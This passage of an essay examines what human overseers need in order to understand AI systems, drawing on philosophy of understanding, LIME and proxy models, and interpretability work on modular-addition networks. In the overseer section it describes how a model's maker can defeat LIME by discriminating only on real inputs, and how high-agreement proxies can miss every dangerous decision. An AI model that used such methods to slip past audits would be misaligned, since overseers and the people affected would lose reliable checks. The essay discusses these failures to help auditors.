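Strevens mostly discusses properties and only sketches how the account would extend to causal structures. Grasping a structure would mean being able to recognize it where it occurs. If Ruth has grasped the structure of the alarm, she should be able to recognize it in a bank's fraud detector that gives points to accounts the bank's staff have already marked as suspicious.

Strevens differs from Hills in holding that grasp depends only on what a person can recognize, not on what they can do with it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number knows exactly what a prime is and can check whether 41 is one, but can do almost nothing else with the idea. This seems right about primes, but recognition is harder to separate from use when the thing grasped is a causal structure. To recognize that the alarm depends on the nurses' worry, and isn't merely correlated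 with it, Ruth has to answer a what-if question about whether the alarm would change if only the worry did. Strevens accepts that recognizing the unobservable properties studied in science, such as electric charge, takes much of the same theoretical knowledge as using them. He also regards grasp as only the first step towards full understanding.

Strevens's account also requires that people be able to do the recognizing without help from others who know more. After the Second World War, physicists hired people to look through photographs of particle tracks. A good scanner could reliably pick out protons with hardly any idea what a proton was. Strevens denies that this skill gave scanners a grasp of protons, because they relied on physicists for the photographs and did not know how to make them. Many overseers work from dashboards that engineers have prepared, so they may be in much the same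 position.

Bourget thinks that all accounts based on reasoning leave something out. In his example, Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. Then a colleague who also smokes learns that he has lung cancer, and Jane quits. The news gave her no evidence that should have changed her estimate of her own risk. Bourget says she finally grasped something she had long believed. He accepts that emotion sometimes changes behaviour directly, but thinks experiences like Jane's often change it by improving a person's grasp of the facts.

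Bourget suggests that grasping consists in conscious experience. A person can learn that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but picturing a basketball beside an apple seed gives a much better grasp of this. From the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres, about 1.412 × 10¹⁸, a person can infer that it is bigger than a house, and can go on drawing such conclusions indefinitely without grasping how big it is. Bourget also argues that the degree of a person's grasp can't be the share of a statement's consequences they can draw. Every statement has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so on that measure nobody would grasp anything.

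The arithmetic is a problem only for a theory that counts every consequence equally. An overseer needs to answer the questions that could come up about the system she oversees, and we can judge how many of those she gets right. Bourget's examples also concern how well someone appreciates a single fact, such as a size or a risk. Grasping a system has more to do with connections between facts, and Ruth needs no particular experience to work out that every patient will score at least 3. But a hospital manager may be like Jane. She may know that the new policy will cause 950 false alarms a month and do nothing about it until she has spent a night on the ward.

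### Whether grasping takes a special ability

Khalifa and the philosopher Emily Sullivan accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that they are special. Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial" (quoted in Grimm). When scientists rule out an explanation's rivals, they learn what would and would not have made a difference, and Khalifa thinks this takes no extra mental ability.

Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, begins with a man whose house burned down because old nine-volt batteries sparked in a box. He knows how such batteries work and sees how he could have prevented the fire. His young daughter, who has heard only that old batteries caught fire, is in the same position as the listener in the coffee shop. Many philosophers conclude that the father has a kind of know-how that she lacks.

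Sullivan replies that simple knowledge takes ability too. A skilled potter can make a vase reliably, even from clay with air bubbles in it, whereas a beginner may make one by luck. Likewise, someone who knows that a traffic light is red, rather than just guessing correctly, would also have got it right if the light had been green. So even knowing one plain fact involves being sensitive to how things might have been. She thinks the abilities involved in understanding are of this same mental kind, unlike the bodily skill of making a vase.

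The traffic light comparison is not quite close enough. A driver's belief changes when the light changes, and Tom's beliefs about the alarm will also change as soon as it starts sounding for everyone. But Ruth knew what would happen while the old policy was still in force.

Someone on Sullivan's side could say that Ruth just knows more facts than Tom. She knows that if the hospital tests everyone, everyone will score at least 3, and that if the nurses stop ordering tests, the alarm will go silent. Amber Riaz, whom Sullivan quotes, calls this "hyper-knowledge", which means knowing both why something is so and why slightly different things would be so. Ruth also worked these facts out by ordinary reasoning, which Tom is capable of too.

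Khalifa and Sullivan are probably right that no special mental power is at work here, but that doesn't help Tom. He already had every fact that Ruth started from, and he could keep collecting facts about the alarm for years without putting them together. He needs practice in reasoning about this particular alarm. Stuart's recent *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* fits this well. It ties practical understanding to skills, which differ from other abilities in that people can learn them, have some control over them, and acquire them for particular tasks.

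### Good predictions without understanding

Tom's predictions were good as long as the policy stayed the same. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) contains an example that shows why this is weak evidence of understanding. The paper is about whether AI systems understand anything, but the example applies equally to people.

Two systems predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, is a table of past observations. On a certain test it gives the correct distance for 83 percent of the inputs. The other, EQUATION, uses a formula from Newtonian physics:

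d = ½gt²

Here d is distance, t is time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, and EQUATION gets only 76 percent of the same test right. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on these results. Dr Benchmark thinks understanding is at least partly a matter of test performance, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which the table leaves implicit at best.

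The two systems differ on new inputs. If the table has entries for 2 seconds and 3 seconds but none for 2.5, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. The formula also shows what to change for an object falling on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. So even a scientist who judges only by performance can prefer EQUATION, if the test includes inputs that aren't in the table.

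Chen and colleagues do not choose between judging a system by its performance and judging it by what is inside, and both methods have difficulties. Internal structure counts for little if it has no effect on behaviour. We would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a brain scan revealed that the law was stored in their head. Good performance, however, always leaves open how far the success extends. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, it may understand falling objects in general or only falling objects in a vacuum. We can find out by running more tests or by looking inside the system for a reason to expect the success to continue.

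Researchers have found the same problem in a real AI system trained on taxi routes. The system became good at predicting routes. But when the researchers used its predictions to reconstruct the street map it was relying on, they found streets that could not exist, an error that its success at predicting routes had not revealed.

Tom's record of past alarms works like LOOK-UP. He may predict next week's alarms better than Ruth if she reasons from her two equations while he remembers that the nurses order fewer tests on Sundays. Choosing between them on the basis of an ordinary week would be a mistake.

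### Feeling that one understands

Experiments published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that Tom shouldn't rely on his own judgment of whether he understands the alarm.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which researchers first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. They also tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

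People rated their understanding of how things work more highly before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Researchers have since found it in children and in adults, including experts.

Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. People overestimated their knowledge less in all of these than they did for causal mechanisms. If the hard task had lowered ratings simply by making people modest, we would expect much the same drop whatever the subject. The illusion seems to be strongest for the kind of knowledge that Grimm thinks understanding requires.

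One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English encourages the confusion. Someone who is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves behave. People who can operate the speaker may answer a question about how to use it without noticing that they were asked about its mechanism. Keil gives the example of cyclists, many of whom think they understand how moving the pedals drives a bicycle forward but are far from right.

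Another possible reason is that people count what they could easily look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make outside information easier to get. People may also mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. An overseer with good documentation and a chatbot to answer questions about it would be at risk of both mistakes.

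Rozenblit and Keil's method also suggests that before a hospital puts someone in charge of an alarm, it could ask them what would happen if every patient had the test. It would learn less by asking Tom and Ruth to rate their understanding out of seven. Tom uses the alarm every day and can recite its rules, so he might well give the same number as Ruth.

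## How complete and how accurate the picture must be

Rating someone's understanding out of seven makes sense only if understanding comes in degrees, and most philosophers think it does. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares a climate scientist with a layperson. The scientist understands better why wildfires have become more frequent, but an explanation in terms of heat and drought can give the layperson some real understanding too. By contrast, a person either knows a single fact, such as that a train leaves at 4:15, or doesn't.

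Nobody has a complete and accurate picture of a large AI model, so the people who oversee one need to know how much their picture can leave out and how much of it can be wrong.

### Degrees and thresholds

Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Baumberger and Brun (2016), in *Dimensions of Objectual Understanding*, propose a similar analysis of understanding a subject by means of a theory. The theory must answer to the facts, and the person must grasp it, be committed to it and have justification for it. Baumberger, in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, extends this analysis to degrees of understanding. On this account, a person must be committed enough to the theory to understand the subject by means of it at all. If she is, she understands the subject better the more use she can make of the theory, the better it answers to the facts and the stronger her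 justification.

The historian of chemistry does not understand burning by means of the phlogiston theory because understanding requires commitment to the theory. On the other conditions, two people can each be ahead in different ways. An engineer who has read the program behind Ruth's sepsis alarm has better grounds than she does for believing that a lactate test adds 3 points. But if he has never wondered why nurses order the test, she still has the better grasp. There may be no good way to combine grounds and grasp into one score out of seven.

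Christoph Kelp proposes a single measure of understanding, the distance from an ideal. Someone with maximal understanding of a thing would know everything about it and how it all connects. The rest of us understand it better the closer we come to this. On this measure, someone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still far from the ideal, because they know hardly any of the connections.

Distance from the ideal is hard to measure, though. Tom hasn't realized that the alarm depends on the nurses' worry, and Ruth may not know who manufactured it. Each lacks one piece of knowledge, but the two gaps clearly aren't equal. Kelp deals with this by saying that to understand something outright, a person must be close enough to the ideal to succeed at the tasks that matter in the context, given the necessary skills and motivation. Only Tom's gap affects the task of overseeing the alarm.

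Baumberger also thinks that the context sets the threshold. Bachmann's account in *The Epistemology of Understanding* centres on this dependence on context and is inspired by a theory of knowledge. According to that theory, a zoo visitor knows she is looking at a zebra if she can rule out the relevant alternatives, such as a horse. She does not need to rule out a mule painted with stripes unless something makes that a serious possibility.

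The context could determine which what-if questions a person must be able to answer to count as understanding a system. Mary understands the subway well enough to redirect passengers when a switch jams, but that knowledge may not be enough if a storm is coming and the city asks her which pumps to protect. "Our engineers understand this model" may be true when a customer asks how to make it run faster, but false when a regulator asks whether it would ever help someone build a weapon. A company can therefore mislead the regulator by repeating what it honestly told the customer.

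### Understanding by means of falsehoods

*Factivity* is philosophers' term for the requirement that understanding rest on true claims. On the strict version, falsehoods contribute nothing to understanding. This avoids giving discarded theories too much credit. Without a requirement of truth, as Páez notes, it is hard to deny that Ptolemy explained the movements of the planets, although he thought they went round the earth. But strict factivity also seems to imply, oddly, that an engineer who uses Newton's physics can't understand why a bridge collapsed, because that physics is strictly speaking false.

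Kvanvig holds that understanding requires only the central claims to be true. A historian can understand a war despite getting the date of a minor battle wrong, but not if they are wrong about who was fighting. Kvanvig is stricter about *idealizations*, the deliberate falsehoods scientists put into models to make them easier to use. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, cites Kvanvig's view that idealized models give understanding only "in an honorific sense".

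The standard example of an idealized model is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no space and never attract one another. There are no such molecules. A more accurate equation, due to Johannes van der Waals, corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

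In the van der Waals equation, *a* represents the attraction between the molecules and *b* the space they take up. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, this equation and the ideal gas law give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39.

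The false assumptions are hard to treat as peripheral, because the derivation rests on them. Catherine Elgin therefore gives up factivity and calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". Grimm describes her comparison with a paint sample in a hardware store, which may differ slightly from the shade called jonquil yellow but can still teach a customer what the shade is like. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make it easy to read. The map must still have the right lines, stations and interchanges, but correcting the distances would make it worse for most passengers.

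Strevens thinks that when physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero in the ideal gas law, they convey that it makes no difference to the behaviour they are explaining, which is very nearly true at low pressure. A reader who interprets the zero this way doesn't have to believe anything false about molecules.

Suppose two students use the ideal gas law. One believes that molecules don't attract each other, and the other knows that the law ignores the attraction. Both make the same predictions about a balloon, but only the second has a reason to be careful when the gas goes into a high-pressure cylinder. Philosophers can disagree about whether the first student understands the balloon. For anyone responsible for the cylinder, it matters much more whether the student knows when ignoring the attraction begins to affect the predictions.

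Elgin's own standard is that a model should be "true enough". In a passage that Páez quotes, she says a model can meet this standard by being approximately true, by being wrong only in irrelevant respects, or by being wrong only about cases we don't care about. She adds that what is true enough for one purpose may not be for another.

### How LIME simplifies one decision

Engineers use deliberate simplifications to study AI models too. Ribeiro and colleagues' tool LIME builds a simple model of how an opaque one behaves around a single input. It does so in five steps:

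1. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the results.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, with the closest copies counting most.
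5. It reports which features matter most in the simple model.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In this formula, f is the opaque model, x is the original input and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting the features it uses. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total as small as possible. When g is a weighted sum, the measure of error is

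L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

with one term for each altered copy z. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For photographs and text, g usually works with a simplified description of the input, such as a list of which patches or words are present.

A loan model with a single input is enough to show what happens. Suppose it calculates an applicant's risk score by squaring their debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. The applicant owes $30,000. LIME tries $20,000 and $40,000 as well, and gives each of these half the weight of the original. Every candidate uses the same one feature, so Ω makes no difference here. The straight line with the smallest weighted error is

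score = 6 × debt − 8.5

| Debt | Opaque model's score | LIME's line |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4 | 3.5 |
| $30,000 | 9 | 9.5 |
| $40,000 | 16 | 15.5 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 51.5 |

The line is a good guide to what would happen if this applicant paid off $10,000, but not to how the bank treats people with large debts. The model refuses an applicant who owes $100,000, but someone who relied on the line would expect the bank to approve the loan. LIME is working as designed, since the weights in step 3 give distant cases little influence, and in this example it didn't sample any.

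The best-known example of LIME's usefulness involves a model that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the model was responding to the snow in the pictures. It had learned from photographs in which wolves appeared against snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. The developers could learn this from LIME's simple model even though that model was inaccurate in many other respects.

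### Proxy models of a whole system

LIME's explanations are *local*, because each covers one decision and its surroundings. A *global* proxy model imitates the opaque model across the full range of inputs. If f is the opaque model and M the proxy, engineers want

M(x) ≈ f(x)

for every input x. They often make the proxy by training it on the opaque model's outputs, and they call the two models student and teacher.

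Páez thinks proxy models are the best way to gain objectual understanding of an opaque model. He argued in 2019 that explanations of a deep neural network cannot meet the traditional requirement of being true, because even someone who examined all its weights could not trace a decision through it. Understanding doesn't require everything to be true, so he thinks people should seek it as scientists do with other complicated things, including by using simplified models. A good proxy has a small set of parts, and people can follow how they depend on one another.

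In the later paper, Páez concentrates on what he calls toy surrogate models, which are proxies simple enough for people without technical training. One of his examples is a decision tree, a branching series of questions, such as whether a patient smokes, that ends in a prediction. Bastani and colleagues extracted the tree from an opaque model of diabetes risk. It was less accurate than the original model, but when the researchers questioned people about which groups of patients the model rated as high-risk, those who had the tree gave more correct answers than those who had a list of rules.

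Páez requires a toy surrogate to approximate the original model reasonably well, and he wants tests to confirm that users can understand it. Developers often omit these tests. He cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating one family of explanation methods, only 36 of which included a user study.

He also warns against treating these proxies as ordinary idealizations. Physicists who ignore friction usually hope to put it back when they have better methods or faster computers. Researchers can't keep restoring detail to a proxy, because it would eventually turn into the opaque model. A proxy also doesn't simply isolate the factors that make the difference, since equally accurate proxies may use different features, a problem that machine-learning researchers call the Rashomon effect.

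For Páez, this means we should judge a proxy by whether it helps people use and manipulate the original model successfully. But two decision trees used as proxies for a parole model may each agree with it 98 percent of the time, one using a prisoner's age and the other using earlier arrests. They will make different predictions about what would happen if the prisoner were older. The overseer can find out which is right only by changing the age and running the parole model again.

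Fleisher defends LIME against critics who call its results rationalizations. Boris Babic and colleagues, for instance, say that such explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding". The critics point out that LIME's simple model works quite differently from the opaque one and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but replies that the same is true of the ideal gas law, and students still learn something about gases from it.

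He finds in LIME three benefits that idealizations bring to science:

- A weighted sum is simple enough for a person to work through with pen and paper.
- By setting the influence of a feature to zero, LIME can flag it as making no important difference, as the ideal gas law does with the attraction between molecules.
- LIME can leave out factors that do make a difference in order to focus on others. Biologists do this when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes it easier to see how an animal can benefit in the long run from returning favours.

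The comparison is helpful, but the zero has opposite meanings in flagging and focusing. A greyed-out part of a photograph may have made no difference to the decision, or LIME may have left it out although a larger change there would have reversed the decision, and the picture looks the same in both cases. A physicist can tell which kind of zero she has by using the van der Waals equation or measuring the gas, but a loan applicant who receives a bar chart from the bank usually has no comparable way to check.

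Fleisher says we should hold LIME to the standards we apply to scientific models, including how well it fits the evidence and predicts new results. He admits that many current uses of LIME may not meet them. LIME and a similar tool called SHAP can rank different features as most important to the same decision. He claims only that no objection in principle rules out understanding through such tools, and I think the ideal gas law is enough to establish this.

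### The objections of Rudin and of Mittelstadt and colleagues

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should avoid opaque models where they can. A proxy model used to explain an opaque one gives a false account of any decision on which the two disagree, and the person affected may not know whether theirs is one of them. If the two always agreed, a bank or court could simply use the proxy instead. Rudin would rather build a model that people can follow from the start, and she argues that such a model is often as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so.

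One of Páez's own examples supports her. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist with two items, the defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, did about as well as opaque models trained on 64 items. A court with such a checklist would have little reason to keep an opaque model and explain it with a proxy.

Fleisher agrees that developers have strong reason to choose the simpler model when it is about as accurate. But many developers find neural networks considerably more accurate for tasks such as translation and image recognition, so Rudin's advice does not solve the problem for people who oversee those systems.

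Another reply, from Oh (2024) in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, is that a model people can read itself simplifies the world, so if we accept that model's imperfect fit, we should be willing to accept a proxy's imperfect fit to an opaque model. Oh asks for *bounded factivity*, which means truth within limits stated in the explanation.

Oh is mainly concerned with science, where researchers can test what an explanation suggests. In Oh's main example, Klein and colleagues trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of the pancreas. Explanations of the models drew the researchers' attention to fat cells near the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers measured the distances and found that the fat cells were significantly closer in people with diabetes. The explanations were useful because they suggested something to measure, even if they misdescribed the models.

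An overseer wants to know about the model itself. If she can read the model that makes the decisions, she can see the rule it applies, though she may still be wrong about the world. If she relies on a proxy, she may be wrong about the rule too. Oh's work also leaves open how to measure whether an explanation's limits are adequate, which an overseer would most need to know.

Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter object that proxies resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. They say a user has to know where a proxy is reliable; otherwise, a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. Páez and Fleisher accept the resemblance to scientific models but count it in favour of proxies.

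The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Páez also wants the limitations of proxies to be fully disclosed, and Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that people can use a proxy to answer what-if questions in the range where it is accurate. Both sides would let the loan applicant use LIME's line at $30,000, provided someone tells her not to use it at $100,000.

### What is true enough for an overseer

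Even if a proxy agrees with an opaque model on 98 percent of a million decisions, the two still disagree on 20,000. Suppose 500 of the model's decisions are dangerous. The proxy's usefulness for finding them depends on which decisions the two disagree on.

| Proxy | Disagreements | Overall agreement | Dangerous decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 20,000 | 98% | 490 of 500 |
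| Errors include every dangerous decision | 20,000 | 98% | 0 of 500 |
| Always predicts a safe decision | 500 | 99.95% | 0 of 500 |

The proxy in the last row has the best score but is worthless to an overseer. Training a proxy to agree with the original as often as possible can produce one like this, because 500 cases in a million hardly affect the average.

Checking a random sample may not reveal the problem. If an auditor compares the two models on 1,000 decisions, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of them is dangerous. She would need to check about 6,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous decision.

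She can do better by running both models on all million cases and reading the ones where they disagree. With the middle-row proxy, one in 40 disagreements is a dangerous decision, compared with one in 2,000 among all decisions. With the top-row proxy, the disagreements include only about ten dangerous decisions, but the proxy predicts the other 490, so its rules may show her what leads to them. An imperfect proxy can therefore be useful to someone who examines the cases it gets wrong.

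This still won't find a failure that the million cases didn't contain. The auditor also can't assume that the altered inputs used by a tool like LIME will reveal it. Páez cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model's maker can defeat LIME. The altered copies often look unlike real cases, so the maker can build a model that discriminates by race on real applications but not on the copies.

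Elgin allows a model to be wrong about cases we don't care about. Most users of an AI model can reasonably ignore something that happens once in 2,000 decisions. An overseer's job exists largely because of such cases, so for her a picture is true enough only if relying on it would not make her miss the failures she is supposed to catch. High average accuracy doesn't establish this, so she needs to know how often the picture is right about dangerous decisions, and in what range of conditions anyone has checked.

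The direction of the errors matters too. The ideal gas law gave too high a pressure for the carbon dioxide in half a litre, so an engineer who trusted it would buy a stronger cylinder than she needed. If it had given too low a pressure by the same amount, she might have bought a cylinder that could burst. Likewise, an overseer can tolerate many false warnings from a proxy if that means it misses very few dangerous decisions, as long as she still has time to investigate the warnings.

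How much detail an overseer needs depends on the failure she is looking for. To find out whether a loan model penalizes people for their age, she may only need to change the age on many realistic applications and see whether the model's decisions change. If the failure depends on a rare combination of inputs that nobody has thought to try, a proxy fitted to ordinary cases is unlikely to reveal it. She would have to search for such inputs or find the part of the original model that responds to them.

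## How well researchers have understood particular neural networks

Researchers have tried to find the working parts of neural networks ranging from a calculator with about 226,000 parameters to commercial language models. One measure of their progress is which what-if questions a person can answer from their findings without running the network. Someone with pencil and paper can answer many such questions about the calculator, but the answers for language models mostly concern one task or one prompt at a time.

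### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from its weights. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. After training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, it added nearly all the others correctly.

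The network represents each number as a point on a circle. It then adds the angles of the two points and compares the result with every possible answer. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the network adds the angles of a and b by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score

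cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, where w is 30°, the sum 10 + 3 goes like this:

1. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.
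3. The answer 1 is at 30° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one circle, for example, each number is 14 places on from the one before. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number after it scores about −2.

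Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies (one for each circle), and fell by 70 percent when they removed everything except those five. They also found that short formulas in sines and cosines could approximate the activity of 433 neurons. When they replaced those neurons with the formulas, the error rose by only 3 percent and the network still gave the same proportion of correct answers.

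The account also explains *grokking*, a change that networks like this one go through during training. They soon answer all the training examples correctly but fail on new ones, and then, much later, they quite suddenly get the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage. It memorized the examples during the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The circles formed gradually over the next 8,000, while performance on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorized. Even so, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would come.

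Later work explains more about how training produces the circles. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and the neuron's starting weights determine which one wins. So researchers can now answer a what-if question about training (which frequency would have won if the starting weights had been different) as well as several about the finished network.

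A formula extracted from a network can still predict the network's behavior poorly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on addition data with so many wrong answers that they scored only 0.40 percent. The researchers read the angles off the networks' weights and built tidied-up versions, which scored 95.8 percent. They take this as a sign that the right algorithm was already in the weights. Even if they are right, using the tidied-up versions to predict the original networks' answers would have given the wrong prediction nearly every time. It therefore matters that Nanda and colleagues checked their formulas inside the network.

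### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in different ways. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. The ordinary one used the method just described, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention heads to always weight both numbers equally, and that network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

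The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, at the other end of the same line. All three sums equal 6 modulo 12, so the network can tell the sum from the line. The two methods score an answer c as follows:

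Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10. For such pairs the factor is zero, so every answer gets the same score. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another.

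Both networks added perfectly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. But when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Someone who had read only about the Clock network would have predicted the wrong result for the Pizza network.

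Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained may have used neither method. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34 percent of those with one layer, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Other researchers think the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they look. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. People can find a number from its remainders in a similar way. For example, 14 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2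 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that in Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, the Clock and the Pizza had nearly identical internal geometry.

The better description depends on the what-if question. McCracken and colleagues can say how many circles a network is likely to need for a larger modulus, because their theory predicts that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments support this. A person needs the more detailed account to predict what will happen to 1 + 7 when only one circle is left.

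One step remained unexplained in both methods. Researchers knew what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an answer for Pizza networks. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its contribution is like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

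∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

taken over the whole circle, where k is the frequency. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by only 3 to 5 percent. They also found that each neuron has a weaker second frequency, which helps with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. As a result, the Clock formula fits this supposed Pizza network's scores better than the Pizza formula does.

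A network may also look hard to understand because researchers are using the wrong tool. Several studies suggested that networks multiply by a messier method than the one they use to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mess disappears when researchers write each number as a power of a fixed number and order the numbers by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network is again adding on a circle, but it is adding exponents.

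### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to measure how well someone understands a network. They turn the explanation into a proof that the network's average accuracy is at least some number b:

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

The proof is better if it is short, meaning that a computer can check it in few calculations, and if b is close to the true accuracy. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy without understanding the network by running it on every input, but that proof is extremely long. Anyone can also prove immediately that the accuracy is at least zero. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a proof that is shorter than the first and has a higher b than the second.

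Researchers tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no ordinary neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 5, 20, 21 and 8, most of the attention goes to 21, so the network outputs 21.

A proof can use this knowledge to skip calculations. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference to the network, for instance, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking them all. These are the average results for four of the proofs:

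| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separates the network's main paths and ignores order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses much more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but combines the parts more crudely | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, so understanding did not improve both length and guarantee at once. Its benefit is clearer in proofs of similar length. The last two proofs in the table take about the same number of calculations, but the third uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary, and its guarantee is twice as high. Gross and colleagues also found that guarantees tended to be better when a simplified description was closer to what a network did, but the relationship was only moderately strong, and they call the evidence suggestive.

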